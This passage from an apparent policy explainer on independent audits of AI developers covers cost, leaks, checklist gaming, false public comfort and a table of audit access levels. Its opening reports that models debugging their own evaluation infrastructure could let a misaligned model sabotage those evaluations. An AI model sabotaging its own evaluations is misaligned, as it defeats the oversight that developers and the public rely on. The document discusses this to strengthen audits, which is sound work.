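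According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the infrastructure for the models' own evaluations, which would give a badly misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage them. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by using a different company's model for that work.

### Objections to audits

#### Cost

Audit fees would be a small expense for the largest developers. Even for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of a year's revenue. Staff time and delayed releases would probably cost more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are also under pressure from the pace of development and soaring computing costs.

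Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something and that careful companies could fall behind competitors if only they pay for them. They expect automation to reduce some of the costs, and would reserve the deeper levels of auditing for the most advanced developers and the greatest risks. These measures address the expense better than the competitive disadvantage, because a voluntary system can't require careless companies to pay for audits too.

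#### Leaks

Each person with access could leak information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with log-probabilities might be able to work out a model's size, and that one who works for several companies could accidentally pass on know-how. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Other industries handle similar risks with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of which files a visitor opened. These measures should be adequate for most work at levels 1 and 2. Protection for deeper access is less developed. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but as of January 2026 they had tested it only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

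#### Box-ticking

If auditors use a fixed checklist, companies will learn to satisfy it. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when something looks wrong, and attack controls as hired hackers do when testing a company's security. Auditors could also record their questions and criteria for success before seeing any results.

People can compare two companies only if their auditors did similar work, which limits how much freedom auditors can have. A sensible compromise is to use a common checklist for what company records should show, such as whether the right committee approved a release, and let auditors decide how to try to get past a filter.

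#### False comfort

The public may believe that an audited company is safe. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap, because many people think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, what it left out and why. For example, a level 1 auditor might write that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

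The hardest objection to answer is that a company's advertising or a headline may reduce a carefully worded audit report to "independently audited". The careful wording helps those who read the report, and a contract could give the auditor the right to correct such claims in public. Without audits, though, people would still have to rely on the companies' own reassurances, which have often had fewer stated limits.

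### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Neither the White House accord nor the December statement specifies how much the six companies' auditors may see, so the quality of the audits will depend on each contract. The table applies the levels to terms that a contract could set.

| | Below level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Only the company's written procedures or its own risk report | Several versions of a model, with and without filters, and some internal documents | Also testing logs, records of computing use and decisions, and the power to switch off every safeguard |
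| **Interviews** | None | A few key staff | Staff from safety, security, policy and product teams |
| **Time** | A few days | Weeks to a few months | Several months at least |
| **Standard** | Whatever the company intended its controls to do | Stated criteria, applied mainly to one system | Stated criteria, checked against what staff actually did across the company |
| **Reporting** | No statement of what the auditor examined | Scope, level and conclusions, with any conflicts of interest | Also the terms of the auditor's contract |

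A review by a skilled and honest auditor can still fall in the left-hand column. Jurkovic and colleagues were open about the limits of their October review, but another review based only on a company's own report would probably fall below level 1.

The first audits may be limited by lack of time. An auditor hired on 31 December has one month before the date by which the companies aim to have their board committees meet. That is barely enough for a level 1 audit and too short for level 2, unless the auditor has already been working inside the company. Anthropic could appoint one of its current evaluators, which include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but the other companies may have to use auditors who are new to them.

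Even a deep audit could provide little assurance of safety if it holds the company to a weak standard. An assurance level describes only how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, so a level 2 auditor could establish with some confidence that a company's controls meet weak targets.

Even a level 2 audit does little for public confidence if only the board sees the findings. A company could improve on this by publishing a single page that names the auditor, the systems it examined, the time it had and any access the company refused. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor count a refusal against the company if there was no good reason for it.
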